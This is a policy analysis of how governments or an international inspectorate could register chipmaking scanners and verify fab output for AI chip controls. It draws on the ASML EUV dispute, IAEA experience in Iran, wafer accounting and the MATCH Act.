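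That leaves a lot to the judgement of companies with money at stake. By the committee's figures, the five toolmakers earned $38 billion from China in 2024, which was 39 percent of their revenue. A company in that position might be slow to become suspicious. Requiring the companies to report every tool's location on a fixed schedule would be safer, because officials could then look for discrepancies themselves. Since ASML answers to Dutch authorities and Nikon to Japanese ones, the practical approach is probably to keep three national registers and compare serial numbers across them.

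Under an international agreement, an inspectorate would hold the register and compare states' declarations with delivery reports from toolmakers, including Chinese ones. It could keep the details confidential and publish only national totals, to protect the commercial secrets of companies such as Intel, Samsung and TSMC.

### Beacons, logs, seals and relocation detectors

A location beacon is the simplest device to add to a tool. Satellite signals are too weak to reach most places inside a fab, so the beacon would need an outside antenna, a mobile network or the kind of timed reply proposed for AI chips. An owner could jam the beacon, feed it false signals, or unscrew it and leave it behind when moving the scanner. Storing the beacon's secret key in the scanner's control computer would make it harder to leave the beacon behind, because the owner would also have to leave the computer and find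 a replacement. Timed replies are also too imprecise to reveal that a scanner had moved from an old production line to an advanced one in the next building.

Machine logs contain much more information. A scanner records its exposures, its faults and the gradual drift of its optics, and the maker's engineers use this data to diagnose problems. Forging months of plausible logs for a particular machine would be hard, but an owner can easily disconnect the machine and give respectable reasons, such as cybersecurity or protecting trade secrets.

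Disconnections would also happen by accident. ASML counted 314 EUV scanners in operation worldwide, according to *US tells ASML it's concerned China may have top chip tool* (Hawkins and Leonard, Bloomberg, June 2026). If each one lost its connection once a year for an innocent reason, someone would have to investigate about six disconnections a week. An ASML engineer already at the fab could settle most of them in minutes, but a government that relied on the engineer's answer would be trusting ASML.

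Seals and cameras come from nuclear inspection. A seal has a unique pattern and breaks visibly if someone opens what it closes. A seal on the covers of a working scanner would not last long, because engineers have to open them for maintenance. Inspectors could instead seal the fixings that hold the scanner to its base, which nobody needs to disturb except to move it. A camera aimed at the base would reveal less about the owner's production process than one aimed at the whole room. Neither device stops a determined owner. Inspectors find a broken seal only when they next visit, and a camera is useless to them if the owner cuts its power or withholds the recordings.

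Some makers of precision machine tools, including the Japanese-German company DMG Mori, fit relocation detectors to their computer-controlled lathes and milling machines, which can cut metal parts for weapons. If a sensor detects that someone has moved a machine, the controller stops it from running. The owner then has to contact the manufacturer, which checks the new location and restores the machine only if it approves the move.

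A relocation detector works without a network connection and disables the machine when triggered, whereas a scanner can go on printing chips after its beacon goes silent. But an owner with good engineers might replace the detector's controller or spoof its sensor, and a corrupt employee of the manufacturer might sell the unlocking codes. False alarms would also be expensive. If an immersion scanner locked itself for two days after an earthquake, its owner would lose about 130 finished wafers, enough for about 2,000 AI chips, on the central estimates for a 7-nanometre AI chip.

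Scanners already have a partial equivalent, since they have to align patterns to within a few nanometres and need careful recalibration after a move. A detector would therefore add least to EUV scanners, which their owners can hardly run without ASML, and more to immersion scanners. It would be most practical on new machines, because the maker would need the owner's cooperation to fit one to a scanner already working in a fab, and an owner who planned to move the scanner would refuse.

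### Miller's prediction and what followed

At the same event in March 2024, Miller predicted that the United States and other governments could soon require GPS-like tracking on complex chipmaking tools. He said many companies already had some such capability and would be open to the idea because they wanted to know where customers were reselling machines. He thought tracking would show governments when tools were moving towards the Russian border or between facilities inside China.

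More than two and a half years later, no supplier state appears to have imposed such a requirement. The select committee's recommendation of October 2025 came closest. The MATCH Act, the main American bill on chipmaking tools, did not include it in the version that went before a House committee in April 2026. That version, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would supplement the list of chokepoint tools with a yearly list of the Chinese fabs that warrant controls, along with their owners. The yearly list would be a useful directory of sites, but nobody would have to record the location of individual machines. The act would also expire after five years, long before most scanners wear out.

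Congress has pursued tracking much further for chips than for chipmaking tools. CSIS notes that the Chip Security Act would require location checks for chips and would also make exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It would be a little odd to require location checks for a chip costing tens of thousands of dollars but not for a far more expensive scanner. This is probably because legislators want to stop sales of the most important tools to China altogether, which would remove the need to put trackers on new ones. But a ban on new sales would not help anyone track the several hundred immersion scanners that China already has.

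### Locating a tool and disabling it

A maker that can locate a tool may not be able to switch it off. ASML has repeatedly said in public that it can locate its EUV scanners. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in an interview reposted as AIChief's *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet no one is coming for us* that ASML was tracking the shipped machines that customers were using, and that the others had been "dismantled and came back to us". In December 2026 he repeated that ASML knew where every EUV machine was and how it was running, according to *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. According to the headline, ASML thoroughly checked all 314 machines, but the article describes no physical check.

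The evidence that ASML can disable scanners remotely is thinner. It comes mainly from Bloomberg's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* (May 2024). Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that ASML had reassured Dutch officials it could shut down its EUV machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024) observed that it was unclear how ASML would do this to equipment inside a Taiwanese factory, though the machines need regular servicing. ASML may well have the ability, but no public test or technical description confirms it. The statements about locating and disabling scanners also concern EUV machines, while China's fabs use immersion scanners.

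The maker could shut down a scanner by sending it a command to stop, but an owner could block this by disconnecting the scanner beforehand. Alternatively, the scanner could need a new authorisation every month and stop if none arrived. This would still work if the owner disconnected the scanner, but a hacker or a failure at the maker could then halt legitimate fabs all over the world.

Supplier states might accept these risks to keep a captured fab from working, but an international agreement would do better to leave the shut-off out of its tool register. Few governments would allow a foreign company or a rival state to stop their chip industry, and inspectors can record a scanner's location without that power. A shut-off would also do little to prevent reverse engineering, because engineers can take apart and study a disabled scanner. Withholding service and parts is a slower but much better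 documented way to stop a tool.

### The June 2026 dispute over an EUV scanner

A dispute between Washington and ASML tested how far the company's records can be relied on. Hawkins and Leonard reported that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's leaders in a series of meetings that he was concerned an EUV scanner might have reached China. After a meeting in April, ASML began circulating a document in Washington titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China". According to the document, 314 scanners were in operation, 26 had been decommissioned, and none of them were in China. ASML also said that it could automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behaviour, or loss of connectivity" and that customers could not relocate a scanner without its help.

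Senior US officials said anonymously that they had evidence ASML had sent China components that could go into EUV machines and special equipment for transporting them. They refused to show Bloomberg the evidence, citing its sensitivity, and would not say whether they had seen evidence of a complete scanner. TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* points out that they did not explain why they had taken no public enforcement action.

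ASML argued that it would be close to impossible to move an EUV scanner, let alone run one, without the company knowing, because the machine is about the size of a school bus, weighs some 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing (summarised in Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

The scanner's 180 tonnes, spread over 250 crates, average 720 kilograms a crate, and ASML routinely sends such loads by air. Dismantling the scanner without damage would be much harder than moving its weight, and the alleged transport equipment matters for that step. If China had obtained it, ASML's claim that nobody can move a scanner without the company would be weaker.

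The need for service is a good reason to doubt that a scanner is secretly making chips in quantity. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that Chinese engineers are studying one, since a disassembled scanner doesn't need servicing.

The denial was also narrower than the accusation. *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, by Shah, Dey and Peverieri, reports that ASML told Reuters it had never sent China an EUV scanner, or any parts or other equipment "specially designed to be used in" one. The officials had spoken of components that *could* be used in one. Both statements would be true if ASML had shipped a laser part or a pump that fits both EUV and older scanners. Transport equipment is arguably used with a scanner rather than in it, although ASML evidently meant to deny that allegation too.

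An independent register could have settled the question of complete scanners made by ASML. Without one, the company had to prove a negative. Inspectors could have used a register to check all 340 serial numbers, visiting the 314 working machines and tracing what became of the other 26. They would have had to visit nearly all the working machines, because if one of the 314 were missing, a random sample would need to include 299 to have a 95 percent chance of revealing it. That many visits would be manageable because the machines are concentrated in the fabs of a few companies.

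The inspectors would also have needed to check that the list was complete. The total of 340 EUV scanners looks about right, since ASML's published sales for 2017 to 2025 add up to a little over 300, and older machines and deliveries in early 2026 could plausibly account for the rest. But a count this rough could easily miss one scanner. A better check would be to compare ASML's list with the number of EUV optics sets Zeiss had delivered, since ASML cannot build a scanner without one.

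Even a perfect register of scanners would not have resolved the allegation about parts. The Dutch foreign ministry told Reuters that equipment, components and technology need a licence if they explicitly fall under the control lists, so exporting an unlisted part leaves no licensing record. The register also could not have included a machine that China built itself. Shah and colleagues cited an earlier Reuters report that former ASML engineers had built a prototype there.

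Tracking every part would be impractical, because an EUV scanner has around 100,000 of them. Inspectors could reasonably follow perhaps ten major modules, such as the light source, the projection optics and the wafer stages. The 314 working scanners would then need 3,140 entries, plus entries for spares and for modules from dismantled machines. A shipment of one of these modules to China would stand out, but officials would again have to rely on intelligence to detect shipments of ordinary pumps and cables.

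Better records would not have given anyone the authority to investigate, either. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said any inquiry would be a matter for Dutch customs and that the government had taken no action over the American allegations. Export controls did not allow the United States to inspect the suspected site in China or compel the Netherlands to act, so the two sides briefed journalists instead. Under an international agreement, the United States could have given its evidence to inspectors and asked them to visit the site.

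Masahiro Wakasugi, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, doubted that ASML had lapsed. He argued that China would probably need other restricted foreign tools to make advanced chips with an ASML machine, and that it is increasingly able to make better chips with older equipment. American officials may therefore have mistaken China's progress with older equipment for evidence of a smuggled scanner. This is quite plausible, and a register would have helped to confirm it by ruling out smuggling, the most alarming alternative.

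### What inspectors lost in Iran

The nearest precedent for registering production machines is the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, whose critical parts are rotor tubes (thin cylinders that spin extremely fast) and bellows (flexible joints between lengths of tube). The deal required Iran to give the IAEA an inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows, and allowed inspectors to count and number them.

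Iran also had to declare the equipment that made these parts and its location. This included flow-forming machines, which squeeze metal into thin tubes; filament-winding machines, which build tubes out of carbon fibre; and the mandrels around which the tubes take shape. The IAEA could monitor this equipment continuously, including with cameras and seals, to verify that Iran used it only for centrifuges the deal allowed. These arrangements were supposed to last 20 years.

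They broke down much sooner. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the extra monitoring. A temporary arrangement kept the cameras running, but Iran held on to the recordings. That June, sabotage at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj destroyed one camera and damaged another, and the recordings from the destroyed camera went missing. Inspectors could not install replacements for about six months, during which the workshop resumed production. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board censured it, Iran removed all the cameras it had accepted under the deal.

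Inspectors had lost "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record that lets them account for an item without finding it again. The IAEA reported in September 2022 that it would have to establish a new baseline if monitoring resumed. It said this would take considerable time, and the result would be uncertain even with Iran's recordings and cooperation. In 2023 Iran let inspectors put some cameras back in workshops at Isfahan, but again kept the recordings. The IAEA later concluded that it would not be able to restore continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, rotor tubes and bellows.

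Some of this would be easier with scanners than with centrifuges. Iran makes its own centrifuges, so no outside company could tell the IAEA how many it had built while the cameras were off, and they are small enough to hide in large numbers. ASML could tell inspectors how many scanners it had delivered to a country, and they could look for each one by serial number once they regained access. An agreement could also avoid one of the weaknesses of monitoring in Iran by having cameras and logs send their data to the inspectorate immediately, so that a state that stopped cooperating could not withhold earlier records.

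A gap in the record of what the machines did would be harder to repair. Iran's workshops went about 11 months without cameras, from their removal in 2022 to their partial return in 2023. In that time, on the central estimates, one immersion scanner could print enough dice for about 350,000 AI chips. Inspectors who then found the scanner in its registered place, with the seal on its base intact, would still not know what it had printed.

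## Checking what declared tools produce

A scanner that never leaves its registered place can still make undeclared chips, so inspectors would have to check the fab's output as well as its machines. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sketched the tool register described earlier and suggested most of the ways to check output, including instruments on the machines and monitoring at the exits. Inspectors could also sample finished wafers. Baker thinks the main methods together could have at least a 90 percent chance of detecting a large stock of secret chips. This estimate is a judgement based on nuclear precedents, and nobody appears to have tried the methods in a fab.

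Nearly all of them require access that only an international agreement would give. Under export controls, supplier states rely mainly on what foundries (fabs that make chips for other companies) outside China learn about their customers.

### Counting wafers at the scanner

The simplest instrument would count wafers as they enter a scanner. Suppose a fab's only immersion scanner makes 1.2 million passes in a year, and the fab reports 20,000 finished wafers of phone processors at 50 passes each. Those wafers account for 1 million passes. The other 200,000 would be enough for 4,000 more wafers, or about 63,000 Ascend 910Cs on the central estimates.

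The fab could explain the gap by saying that its process takes 60 passes per wafer. To test this, inspectors could follow randomly chosen wafers through the line and count their passes. A smaller gap would be harder to interpret, because fabs strip and re-expose a wafer when a layer is badly aligned. If honest fabs repeat 2 percent of their passes, a fab that repeated none could claim to repeat 2 percent and have enough spare passes to make 7,600 AI chips a year.

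Identifying each wafer would work better than counting passes. Wafers usually carry an engraved code, which a camera at the scanner's loading port could read. A wafer whose code was not on the inspectors' list would be as clear a violation as an unregistered scanner. The owner might engrave the same code on two wafers, but that code would then appear twice as often as it should. Baker also suggests monitoring the machines' power supply, which would show roughly how heavily they were being used but not what they were making.

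### Accounting for every wafer

Inspectors could compare the counts with the fab's stock records. Nuclear inspectors do this with uranium and call the result a material balance. For a fab, it would be:

unaccounted wafers = opening stock + blanks received − wafers shipped − wafers scrapped − closing stock

Suppose a fab starts the year with 25,000 wafers in process, receives 104,000 blank ones, ships 98,000, scraps 4,000 and ends the year with 26,500 in process. That leaves 500 wafers unaccounted for, enough for about 7,900 AI chips. Wafers are in one respect easier to account for than nuclear material, which a plant may hold as powder, pellets and mixed scrap that inspectors have to weigh and analyse. Wafers can be counted individually, so an honest fab's balance should come to zero.

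A cheat would therefore falsify the other entries, most obviously by reporting good wafers as scrap, so the fab would have to keep its broken wafers until inspectors had counted them. The fab could also buy blank wafers without recording them. Inspectors would check wafer makers' sales records for such purchases, but a cheating state could order a domestic wafer maker to leave a delivery out.

A fab could hide working dice even more easily by reporting them as failures. On the central estimate, 49 of the 80 dice on a 910C wafer don't work. If the fab reported 53 failures per wafer, it could keep about an eighth of its good dice and still account for every wafer. To catch this, inspectors would have to retest a sample of the rejects or watch the fab destroy them.

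The fab's purchases of photoresist and gases would provide a rougher check. Scher and Thiergart doubt that raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. This is a serious problem for inspectors searching a country for an undeclared fab, but it matters less at a declared fab, where they only want to know whether it processed more wafers than it reported. The amount of material per wafer varies between products, however, so a discrepancy of a few percent would be weak evidence of unreported production.

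Scher and Thiergart estimate that a system for tracking materials would take one to three years to set up. They see no major technical obstacle to inspecting and continuously monitoring fabs, and think this could begin within a year. They have low confidence in most of these estimates, which assume political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks.

### Hidden routes out of the building

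Wafer counts and stock records can agree and still be wrong if wafers leave by a route that inspectors don't know about. Inspectors would therefore need floor plans and access to every room, to look for closed-off areas and unexpected connections.

Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, described one such connection, a "wafer bridge" with an automated overhead track that could carry wafers between two SMIC buildings. One building made advanced chips and was on the US Entity List, which bars suppliers from selling controlled goods to listed buyers without a licence. The other ran only older processes, so it could import most foreign tools. Patel and colleagues argued that the two were effectively one fab. A tool could stay in the unlisted building, as declared in its export papers, and still process wafers for the listed one.

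They inferred this use from the layout and presented no evidence of particular wafers crossing. The inference is reasonable, since the track exists to move wafers. They also pointed to Pengjin, an unlisted company in what they call Huawei's fab network. Pengjin was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced chips, and staff could carry sealed boxes of wafers between the two.

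Patel and colleagues concluded that governments should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable and assume that they cannot control how a tool is used once it arrives. This seems right for export controls, because BIS may be able to see a bridge between two buildings in satellite images but cannot count what crosses it. Inspectors under an international agreement could put a counter on the bridge or, more simply, treat the two buildings as one site and monitor its exits.

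Inspectors have monitored factory exits before. Scher and colleagues recount that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile plants. Inspectors at the gates could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, but they were not allowed inside the trucks or the plant.

Wafers are much easier to smuggle out of a factory than missiles. A 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 130 grams, so the 170 wafers needed for 1,600 H100-equivalents weigh about 22 kilograms. Inspectors would have to check every box and bag, and match each shipment to the fab's records. People and goods enter and leave a cleanroom through only a few controlled doors, which makes this easier.

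### Telling AI chips from phone chips

Even a complete count of wafers would not show whether the wafers held phone processors or AI processors. The large HBM that identifies a finished AI chip is not yet attached at the fab. Scher and colleagues also mention specialised circuits for multiplying matrices as an identifying feature, but modern phone processors contain smaller circuits of the same kind. The most visible clue on a wafer is the size of the dice. A wafer fits about 80 dice the size of the 910C, or about 640 dice of a typical phone processor's size, 100 square millimetres. Inspectors could also use a microscope to look for large repeated blocks of matrix circuits and for the connections to HBM.

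A cheat could split one AI processor into several small dice and join them during packaging. Inspectors would then need to examine the dice more closely or follow them to the packaging plant.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) mentions another option, letting fabs make only authorised designs. Inspectors could approve each design's masks in advance and check which masks the scanner used. This would leave less room for argument about what counts as an AI chip, but customers would have to show inspectors their designs.

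Inspectors would not need to examine every wafer. Baker gives a formula for sampling AI chips that works equally well for wafers:

samples needed = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

p is the desired probability of detection, N is the total number of wafers, and M is the number that violate the agreement. Suppose a fab finishes 100,000 wafers a year and declares them all as phone processors. If 6,300 actually carry 910C dice, enough for 100,000 AI chips, 36 random samples would give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 170 do, inspectors would need about 1,350 samples, or nearly four a day.

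The fab must not be able to guess which wafers inspectors will choose. It could report the codes of its finished wafers, hold the wafers for a few days, and only then learn which ones to present. Baker suggests a similar holding period for chips in warehouses and data centres. Sampling would not reveal wafers that the fab had left off its list, so inspectors would still need the counters and exit checks.

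### When an open fab has a hidden customer

A fab can also account for every wafer and still supply a forbidden buyer. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that Huawei had evaded TSMC's weak customer checks by getting thousands of advanced wafers through Bitmain, Sophgo and other Chinese design firms. They considered this a small quantity compared with the tens of thousands of wafers that SMIC produced for Huawei's AI processors.

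The later allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips implies many more wafers. If the dies were the size of the 910C's and 63 percent of them worked, TSMC would have used about 40,000 wafers. That is still only 3 percent of what TSMC makes in a month, so the orders may not have stood out by volume.

Counting wafers would not have exposed this. Under an international agreement that tracked every AI chip to a declared data centre, inspectors would have noticed when the chips failed to arrive. Export controls, by contrast, depend on the foundry knowing what it is making and for whom.

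The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that foundries often don't know whether the chips they make exceed the performance limit. A customer may misstate a chip's performance. Its contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, and performance can be hard to judge from the file anyway. Earlier guidance treated chips with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as suspicious, but chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limit. A customer could also order a die just below the threshold and have another company package it into something more powerful.

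BIS therefore shifted to facts that a factory can check. A foundry knows which process it is using and can confirm the transistor count with the packaging company. Since January 2025, BIS has presumed that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless the foundry or packager can show otherwise. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) lists three ways to do so. A designer that BIS has approved or authorised can attest that the chip is below the performance limit. Alternatively, the foundry can verify the transistor count if it packages the chip itself outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, or an approved packaging company can verify it.

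In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed these options. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the change will give the government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that have advanced chips made elsewhere. The rule took effect on 19 November and is open for comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

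According to a Korean trade report by 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a transistor count from the foundry or packager no longer suffices if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These designers now need approval or authorisation from the US government. The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in South-East Asia and splitting AI processors into dice below the usual limit of 30 billion transistors. Small design firms had been the main users of the options that BIS has now closed to these countries.

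The new rule should make it much harder for a Chinese design firm to order AI dies for Huawei in its own name. It is weaker against a front company that is based in a country not on the list and can hide its Chinese parent. It also does little about the chips SMIC makes for Huawei inside China.

Under an international agreement, inspectors could likewise presume that every wafer from an advanced line carries AI chips until the fab shows otherwise. A fab that obstructed the sampling would then use up its allowance of AI chips, giving it a reason to cooperate.

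### Protecting trade secrets

Chipmakers would object to many of these checks because their production data would be valuable to competitors. The table shows what each check would require and what it might reveal.

| Check | What the fab would have to provide | What this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer counters | Access to the tools' loading ports, and wafer codes | Output, repeated passes, number of passes per wafer |
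| Material balance | Purchase, stock, shipment and scrap records | Total output, suppliers, yield |
| Layout check | Floor plans and access to every room | Choice and arrangement of tools |
| Exit monitoring | Inspectors at every exit, and opened boxes | Size and destination of shipments |
| Sampling | Finished wafers, and sometimes masks | Customers' designs, yield |

Full scanner logs would be especially revealing because they record the settings for each layer and how often the fab has to redo a layer. A rival could learn a good deal from them about the recipe and its problems. Combined with the mask codes, the logs would also show how many wafers each customer had ordered, months before the product went on sale.

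Governments would also object to inspections. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the transparency that lets a state demonstrate compliance may also make it less secure. The United States and Taiwan would worry that Chinese inspectors at TSMC might take home the manufacturing knowledge that China most lacks. China would worry that American inspectors at SMIC might learn which foreign tools and parts the company depends on, and that the United States might use this to tighten export controls.

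A fab would reveal the least by reporting only aggregate counts, which could be how many AI wafers and other wafers it finished each quarter. If it made AI chips for only one company, however, the AI wafer count would reveal that company's orders. Inspectors would also have to verify the counts, perhaps by reading the underlying records at the fab without taking copies.

Foundries already report some customer information to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under the January 2025 rule, authorised designers give information to the foundry, which passes it to BIS. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes the reports as quarterly. No international body collects production counts from fabs, though this has been proposed.

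Sealed instruments could read the detailed data and release only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether every wafer code was on the list. Simpler devices such as seals are well proven, and the IAEA checked about 25,000 of them a year in 2019 and 2020. An instrument that analysed scanner logs would be harder to agree on, because the fab would have to trust that it leaked nothing, and the inspectors that the fab had not altered it.

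Harack and colleagues propose something similar for AI data centres. Special hardware would record what the chips did, and a separate data centre that both sides had checked would analyse the confidential records. They think this could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Adapting it to fabs would take further development, because the instruments would have to observe machines and wafers instead of computations.

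States could also agree on who may inspect, since TSMC might accept Swiss inspectors more readily than Chinese ones. This needs no new technology, and arms-control treaties have used both international inspectorates and inspectors from the rival states. But neutral inspectors might not satisfy the US or China. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues supports independent verification by both countries. For sensitive data centres, it suggests more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors, which would be a sensible compromise for fabs too.

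The most acceptable combination is probably to put sealed wafer counters inside the fab and inspectors at its exits, and to have neutral inspectors enter to check the layout or investigate a discrepancy. Sampling would still be the hardest part to negotiate, because inspectors have to see at least part of a customer's design to identify it.

### How many inspectors it would take

The number of fabs is manageable. Baker noted in 2023 that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each reported fewer than 20 modern fabs, or fewer than 80 in total. A newer count on the same basis is hard to find. Baker's count leaves out the memory makers SK Hynix, Micron and CXMT, as well as Hua Hong, which may now be making 7-nanometre chips. It also includes many fabs that don't make AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in July 2026 that only a handful of relevant fabs existed worldwide.

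This rough estimate assumes that each fab needs three inspection posts, two at exits and one inside. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people, so each fab needs 15. The totals below assume that each inspector costs $200,000 a year, including travel and support. The 200 fabs in the last row are also an assumption.

| Fabs covered | Number | Inspectors | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
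| Leading makers of AI chips | 20 | 300 | $60 million |
| Modern fabs of Baker's four companies | 80 | 1,200 | $240 million |
| A wide range of fabs with immersion scanners | 200 | 3,000 | $600 million |

BIS has approved 24 packaging companies worldwide, and covering one site for each would take another 360 inspectors at the same rate. The total cost of the widest coverage would still be well under a tenth of the cost of one new fab.

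Periodic visits would be cheaper. Inspecting 80 fabs monthly would take 960 visits a year, about a third of the 2,900 inspections that the IAEA carried out annually in 2019 and 2020. But a fab needs only days to print a worrying number of chips, so monthly visits would be enough only if counters and cameras kept reliable records between them.

Interrupting production could cost far more than employing the inspectors. Baker estimated that inspections of AI chips would cost about 0.006 percent of gross world product in lost operating time, compared with 0.002 percent for nuclear inspections. That estimate covers data centres and assumes that inspectors can verify fabs without stopping them. Baker warns that costs could otherwise be much higher.

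Nuclear plants tend to shut down for a full inventory, which can take up to ten inspectors one or two weeks. If a company writes off a $20 billion fab over five years, each idle day wastes about $11 million. Stopping 80 such fabs for two days a year would cost about $1.8 billion, more than seven times the cost of the inspectors. To be affordable, the checks would have to run while the fab kept working, with inspectors stopping a line only to investigate a serious discrepancy.

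## Tools already in China and the dispute over servicing them

Inspectors can compare a fab's output with its scanners' capacity only if they know which scanners it has. Several hundred immersion scanners are already working in China, and no government or company appears to have published a list of them. Estimates come from sales figures and industry insiders, and their margins of error are so wide that a great deal of production could go undetected.

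### How many immersion scanners China has

*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) gives the most specific figure, 350 ASML immersion scanners operating in China, and values them at more than $25 billion. That is about $71 million each, which fits known prices. Its author is pseudonymous and reports 30 years of work in chip lithography. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) says only that there are "several hundred".

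AEI's figure of close to 90 scanners bought in 2024 is also uncertain. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners worldwide that year, and AEI multiplied this by 70 percent, its figure for China's share of sales. If that is a share of revenue, China probably received more than 90 machines, because export rules already keep the newest and most expensive models from Chinese buyers. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which had information from ASML, reported only that a majority of the company's immersion sales in 2024 went to China. If the committee was counting machines, China received at least 65. The difference of 25 scanners could print dice for 9.5 million AI chips a year on the central estimates.

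The figure of 350 excludes any scanners still in crates and any made by Nikon. A 5 percent error in that count would be 17 or 18 scanners. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's total advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, which would require only about 23 scanners.

### Who owns the scanners

The House committee obtained sales data from the five leading toolmakers for 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. Its published findings mostly cover revenue from all kinds of tools and services, so they show who the main buyers are but not how many scanners each one has. State-owned companies provided 69 percent of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, or about $26 billion. Four of the five toolmakers got 45 percent of their Chinese revenue over the three years from companies that the United States now restricts.

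Some of those companies were not yet restricted when they bought the tools, and the committee did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law. BIS licensed sales to SMIC after putting it on the Entity List in 2020. The committee found that the American toolmaker Lam Research may have moved sales from restricted companies to newer companies that replaced them, which the United States restricted only later. A register organised by company would soon be out of date, so a register should track tools by serial number.

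State ownership could make a register easier or harder to compile. Under an international agreement, Beijing could order most of the industry to declare its scanners. But it could also order one company to hand scanners or spare parts to another without an invoice.

### Counting the fleet afterwards

A register that began with new deliveries would omit the tools already in China, which could keep making chips for a long time. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) notes that ASML's servicing can extend a machine's life to 30 years.

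A retrospective inventory would start with the delivery records of ASML and Nikon. Officials would remove from the list any scanners that a reliable witness had seen scrapped, add second-hand machines from other countries, and then try to confirm where every listed scanner is. Supplier states could compile the list without China's consent, but they could look for the scanners only through the makers' service engineers.

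Service visits would be a good way to track scanners already in China. AEI reports that immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and that ASML often provides it on site. If ASML serviced all 350 scanners this often, its engineers would make about 700 visits a year and could confirm the location of every scanner every six months. Officials could then concentrate on scanners that had a delivery record but no recent visit. Some of these would be in storage or repaired by their owners, and the rest would be cause for concern.

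Under an international agreement, inspectors could visit the fabs. A team that checked ten scanners a day would finish in seven working weeks. An owner might try to hide a missing scanner by showing another one at two sites. Inspectors would therefore have to tag each scanner when they first saw it, and should check neighbouring fabs on the same day.

### What service consists of

Several parts of an immersion scanner degrade with use. Its laser fires thousands of times a second, which erodes the electrodes that produce the light, so engineers must periodically replace the laser's main chamber. The light slowly damages the lenses and their coatings. The parts that hold the film of water under the lens have to keep out bubbles and particles while the wafer moves at high speed, and the sensors that align each layer drift. Servicing involves supplying parts, recalibrating the optics and sensors,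 and updating the software. It also depends on engineers who have seen the same faults on many other machines.

A scanner that misses its service usually keeps running for a while, but its alignment gets worse and it spends more time idle, until a part fails that the owner cannot replace. A 7-nanometre line would be affected sooner than one making older chips, because multi-patterning tolerates little misalignment. This would help a policy aimed at AI chips, unless the owner moved its best scanners and parts to the advanced line.

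The maker learns from service visits where its scanners are and how customers use them. Each scanner's laser counts its pulses because its parts wear with each one. An engineer who reads the counter twice a year can estimate how many wafers the scanner has exposed since the last visit. @lithos_graphein says the scanners also generate a stream of data that even the fabs running them cannot see, and that ASML uses it to develop its machines. ASML therefore probably knows more about China's scanners than any Western government does, and no supplier state appears to require it to report this information routinely.

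### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, the American bill that would ban sales of immersion scanners to China, could also end these visits. Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim announced it in April 2026 as the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, and Representative Michael Baumgartner led a House version. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) lists closing "servicing and entity-specific loopholes" among the bill's aims. Current rules bar only particular Chinese companies from buying most immersion scanners, so unlisted companies can still buy them.

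The bill would also name five Chinese chip companies as restricted by law, according to Tom's Hardware. American allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the United States would use its foreign direct product rule, under which it claims jurisdiction over foreign goods that depend on American technology. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that a company that kept servicing tools in violation of the rule could be fined, have its assets seized and lose access to American technology. Losing that access would be very serious for ASML, whose light sources come from its subsidiary in San Diego.

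According to ChinaTalk, the House and Senate versions differ mainly in tone, with the Senate offering allies more incentives and the House more willing to force them. The versions may differ more substantially on servicing. Freifeld reported for Reuters in April that an amended House bill would require licences for servicing equipment, while @lithos_graphein says the Senate version would cut off servicing of immersion scanners. A licence requirement would let officials approve servicing on conditions, but it would amount to a ban if they refused every application.

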